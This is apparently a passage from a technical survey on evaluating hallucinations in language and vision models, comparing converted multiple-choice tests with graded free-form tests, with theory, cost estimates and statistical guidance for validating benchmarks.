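If $p$ is Qwen2-VL-72B's writing score of 65.75%, only about 11% of its sets of drafts would have exactly one clean draft, while 88% would have two or more. A draft picked at random would be clean 66% of the time, whereas a random guess on the test is right 25% of the time. For Fuyu-8B, with a writing score of 11.5%, 61% of the sets would have no clean draft, so even perfect selection couldn't help. Real drafts aren't independent, since some photographs are harder than others, but the calculation shows how unusual a list with exactly one right answer is.

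The pruning study compares the two abilities more directly. Ten random answers from the original Qwen3-8B included a correct one for 57.0% of the questions, so even a perfect selector could not have scored higher using those answers. The same model scored 90.0% on multiple choice. The questions were short and factual, the grading was strict, and the two figures come from slightly different sets of items, but it is hard to attribute a 33-point gap to that. The multiple-choice options included correct answers that the model seldom produced itself.

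The claim that choosing an answer simulates writing one is therefore wrong as a description of what the model does. The scores can still be useful, because Qiu and colleagues found similar rankings for choosing and writing, and that result doesn't depend on the two processes being alike. Using drafts from the tested model would make the simulation closer, but someone would then have to check those drafts for hallucinations.

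### Classification error as a lower bound

Recognising false statements and avoiding them in writing are still related. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that is bad at telling valid responses from wrong ones must also write wrong ones.

For each prompt $c$, let $V_c$ be the set of valid responses and $E_c$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. Let $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$ be the probability that the model writes response $r$, and let $\text{err}$ be its overall probability of writing a wrong response.

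The classification task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", is an even mixture of two kinds of example. Half are valid responses from the training data, and half are wrong responses, with every response in $E_c$ equally likely to be picked. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. A response counts as "valid" if $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$ is above the threshold $1/\min_c |E_c|$, where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong responses to a prompt. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, then

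$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's responses exceed the threshold and how often responses in the training data do.

The factor of 2 comes from the even mixture. Doubling the classification error gives the share of valid training responses below the threshold plus the share of wrong responses above it. The model gives each wrong response above the threshold a substantial probability, so these responses add to the errors it writes. If many valid training responses are below the threshold, the model must also produce responses below it equally often, to within $\delta$. Valid responses below the threshold are few and improbable, so they account for at most the middle term of the inequality, and the rest of the model's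 responses there must be errors.

A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and $\delta$ is 1%, the model must write a wrong date at least 38.5% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the prompts come from the same distribution as in training. The inequality holds for any $\delta$ but is informative only when $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's fit to its training data. Later training can change this, and they stress that hallucinations are not inevitable. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise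 says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its $\delta$ is large.

The bound also weakens when a prompt has many valid responses. If a photograph had half as many valid descriptions as wrong ones, the middle term would be 0.5, and a classification error of 20% would imply nothing about the error rate in writing. This fits the earlier argument that writing gets easier as the number of right answers grows.

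For prompts with exactly one valid response among at least $C$ possible ones, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without $\delta$:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

Here $\text{opt}$ is the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. With four options and an $\text{opt}$ of 20%, every such model errs at least 30% of the time. In this version, the model can only respond with one of the options, so the result puts a minimum on errors in choosing an option but not on errors in free text.

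Both results show only that a model that is bad at classifying responses is also bad at writing them. A model can classify well and still write badly, because the classification task gives every wrong response the same weight, while the model may write one particular wrong response again and again.

Suppose the training data always give someone's true birthday, but a model gives that date a probability of 40% and one wrong date 60%. The threshold is 1/364, so the classifier accepts the true date and rejects 363 of the 364 wrong ones. Its error is only 0.14%, and $\delta$ is zero because every response in the training data or from the model is above the threshold. Yet the model writes the wrong date 60% of the time, or every time if it always gives its most probable answer.

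A converted test could miss this error almost completely. If a builder draws three wrong dates at random as distractors, the wrong date to which the model gives the highest probability has only a 3 in 364 chance (0.8%) of being among them. Otherwise, the true date is the most probable of the four options and the model gets the point. To write a distractor that exposes the error, the builder would need to know that wrong date, and the usual way to find it is to have the model write a free-form answer.

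## Choosing between a converted test and a graded free-form test

People who convert a test may still need free-form answers to find good distractors, so converting it saves work only if the new version is run often. The saving on each run depends mainly on how much text the tested model writes.

### What each run costs

Qiu and colleagues timed models on 1,000 image-text pairs in several test formats. Models chose a continuation much faster than they wrote text, especially the largest models. The timings covered only the tested model, and a judge must also grade written text, so the total time saved was larger than reported. But the timings also left out the work of building the multiple-choice questions, whereas a free-form test of photo descriptions needs little more than photographs and an instruction.

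Chandak and colleagues found no such saving on exam questions. Testing 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond was no cheaper with multiple choice than with written answers and answer matching, even when the large model DeepSeek-V3 did the matching. With the smaller Llama 4 Scout, answer matching could cost less. Most of the cost came from the length of the tested models' responses, and all the models wrote more when they could see the options.

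These results are compatible. Let $t_c$ be the number of tokens a model writes when choosing and $t_w$ the number when answering freely, with $p$ as the price per token and $m$ as the cost of grading one written answer. Ignoring the cost of reading the prompt, choosing is cheaper when

$$t_c \, p < t_w \, p + m$$

In *LongHalQA*, the model replies with a single letter, so $t_c$ is about 1, while a full description can take well over 100 tokens. On an exam question, a model might write 900 tokens of reasoning when it sees the options and 700 when it doesn't. If matching takes as much compute as another 100 tokens, the written answer takes less in total, at 800 tokens against 900.

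Most of the saving in *LongHalQA* therefore comes from skipping the reasoning. Letting a model reason before it picks a letter loses much of that saving, but forbidding reasoning may mean testing the model in a way its users seldom use it.

### What answer matching can't grade

Answer matching needs questions that are specific enough to answer without options and have only one correct answer. Many multiple-choice questions don't qualify. An extreme example is "Which of the following options is correct?" Chandak and colleagues started with about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and had DeepSeek-V3 rate whether each could stand alone. About 5,500 scored at least 8 out of 10. They then checked 800 of these by hand, and 493 passed.

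If those 800 were typical, only about 28% of the original questions would pass both checks. The first cutoff was deliberately high, so it probably removed some usable questions. Far fewer questions were left in law, psychology and history, while questions with numerical answers were more likely to pass. A test builder can rewrite vague questions or list several reference answers. Chandak and colleagues expect new questions with one short answer to be easier to write than better distractors.

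Answer matching can also miss hallucinations in an answer that is otherwise right. Chandak and colleagues instructed the matching model to accept any response that included everything in the reference answer, even if it added more. If the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a reply that names Jon Fosse and then invents his birthplace would probably pass. They also didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague answers or several at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because those are harder to manipulate in this way.

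In a description or summary, the additional material may be most of the text. Suppose the reference description of a table mentions four patterned plates. A model that correctly describes only the cutlery would fail to match the reference, while one that mentions the four plates and a nonexistent candle would pass. The tester could instead ask how many plates there are, but then the model would no longer choose which details to mention.

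### Checking long answers claim by claim

Open-ended text needs a grader that checks individual claims. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims.

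For the three subjects other than programming, a language model extracts individual claims and their citations from the answers. It then searches the web for evidence on each claim, up to five times, and decides after each search whether it has enough. The system downloads promising sources in full, including PDFs, and selects the relevant passages. GPT-5-mini then judges whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is

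$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted claims that could be verified}}$$

In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A grader that checked only whether the paper exists would have missed the mistake.

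Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model since replaced by newer ones, had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. On research questions, web search reduced its rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the sources still did not support 29.5% of its claims. Across seven models, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later in the conversation.

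Fixed options can't test how a model handles sources it chooses itself or follow-ups to its own earlier answers, because the options must be written before the model has chosen or answered anything. The conversations in *LongHalQA* don't solve this, because GPT-4V wrote the earlier turns rather than the model being tested.

However, the 30.2% isn't the share of statements that are false. The rules count a claim as hallucinated if the source supports only part of it. In the legal questions, a wrong year in the citation is enough, even if the model described the ruling correctly. The average also combines per-claim rates for three subjects with a per-answer rate for programming. The judge is imperfect too. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

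Doing this by hand would be slow. The annotators needed around 10 hours for about 120 claims from ten answers, partly because they had to understand the cited papers first. One model's full test has up to 4,500 claims outside programming, which would take about 375 hours at that pace. The automatic searches for ten answers cost about $0.11, or roughly $4 for 4,500 claims, plus the cost of running GPT-5-mini.

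### Which test for which purpose

A converted test is most useful for comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Developers may test hundreds of checkpoints, so the work of building the questions is spread over many runs. The checkpoints also come from the same model, so they lack many of the differences that can change rankings between formats. Likelihood scoring is the safer choice early in training, before a model can reliably answer by letter.

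Likelihood scoring also suits base models, which may continue a free-form question with unrelated text instead of answering it. The grade would then measure whether the model followed the format.

For a fixed set of facts, the choice depends on whether each fact can be given as a short answer. A hospital could use answer matching to test whether models know the maximum dose of each drug in its guidelines, because each question has a short answer that the model has to recall. A fact that takes a whole sentence to express, such as when to prefer one treatment over another, may be easier to test by comparing a true sentence with false edits of it, as in FACTOR.

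Anyone who wants to publish a hallucination rate should grade free-form text. The error rate on a converted test depends on the distractors, so using distractors that are easier to rule out would lower it without any change to the model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the hallucination rates that the company Vectara has published since 2023. Vectara uses a detection model to find hallucinations in text written by other models. Such rates also depend on the detector, so they are meaningful only when reported with the task, the definition of hallucination and the grading method.

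Compressed models need a free-form test too, because pruning can reduce accuracy more on free-form answers than on multiple choice. Wen and colleagues measured each loss as a share of the accuracy the model could have lost in that format. The average was 0.21 for free-form answers, 0.10 when the model wrote an answer to a prompt that included candidate answers, and 0.05 for multiple choice. Milder compression or longer texts could give different results.

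*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) also found that compressed models failed mostly on tasks that required writing, but many of these failures were not hallucinations. When asked to write a description in another language, compressed versions of Qwen3-30B often copied the English opening "This domain" before switching to the requested language. A tester should therefore record what went wrong as well as whether an answer failed.

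### Validating a converted test

Good agreement between formats on one test doesn't guarantee it on another, even for the same models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports scores with and without answer options on three sets of image questions. For five of its models, these scores give a rank correlation between the formats of 0.9 on V*Bench, 0.3 on HRBench-4K and -0.2 on A-OKVQA. Of the five, Qwen2.5-VL scored highest on A-OKVQA with options (86.8%) and lowest without them (30.3%).

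Five models are too few for a precise correlation, and their written scores on A-OKVQA were within about 4 points of each other. Those scores were also 34 to 57 points lower than the multiple-choice ones, so some questions may have been too vague without the options. Either way, each converted test needs its own validation:

1. **Check the questions.** *Tinted Frames* (2026), which converted image questions between formats, had people check that the marked answer was correct and clearly better than the other options. A run with only the options can then reveal shortcuts.
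2. **Use the same items for choosing and writing.** Give every model the same image, document or prefix in both formats, and fix the scoring rule before looking at the results.
3. **Choose varied models.** They should differ in size and family, but several should be close in ability, because those are the hardest to rank.
4. **Grade a sample by hand.** Two people should grade some of each model's written answers without knowing which model wrote them.
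5. **Report two kinds of agreement.** Give the rank correlation with an interval, and also how often the two formats agree on individual items.
6. **Repeat the comparison when models change.**

The number of items determines how small a difference the comparison can detect. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{400}} \approx 0.025$$

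for a score of 55% on 400 items. That is 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 60%. For the difference between two such models, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 3.5 points. A 5-point gap is then only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

To detect a true 5-point gap four times out of five, with the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

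$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}550$$

items per model. This treats the two scores as independent, but models that answer the same items tend to find the same ones hard. If $d$ is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, a paired comparison needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \, (d - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2}$$

items. With $d$ at 20%, that is about 620 items, and with $d$ at 35%, about 1,090. A small pilot run can estimate $d$ before anyone pays for the full comparison.

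Claims from the same conversation are not independent either. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, for example, 15 claims from one conversation provide as much information as about 6 independent ones ($15 / (1 + 14 \times 0.1)$). A tester should therefore add conversations before adding more claims from each.

Hand grading is manageable for short answers. Chandak and colleagues' annotators spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and response, so grading 50 answers from each of 15 models would take one person about 12.5 hours. Long descriptions would take longer. Evaluators can use the hand-graded sample to correct the judge's scores. If the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a judged score of 66% corresponds to a true score of $(0.66 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30)$, or 60%.

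Ideally, the tester would estimate those two rates separately for each model. But if 25 of a model's 50 answers are bad, an estimated acceptance rate of 30% for them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a sample of this size can reveal only large differences in leniency.

For the rank correlation $\rho$ across $n$ models, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

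A correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.98 with 9 models and 0.76 to 0.96 with 20. The tester can also account for errors in the scores themselves by repeatedly resampling the items with replacement and recalculating the correlation. Reporting the correlation among the middle-ranked models alone also helps.

Measuring agreement on individual items requires four counts for each model: items it gets right in both formats, only in multiple choice, only in free-form, and in neither. Written answers that leave out the tested fact need a separate count, like the neutral completions in the FACTOR check.

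A new comparison is worthwhile when a model scores well above the models in the original, comes from a developer with a different approach to training, or reasons before answering when the others didn't. The tester can add such models to the existing comparison and keep the old items so that the results remain comparable. If the new models almost never choose some of the distractors, the builder should also collect new mistakes from those models' free-form answers.
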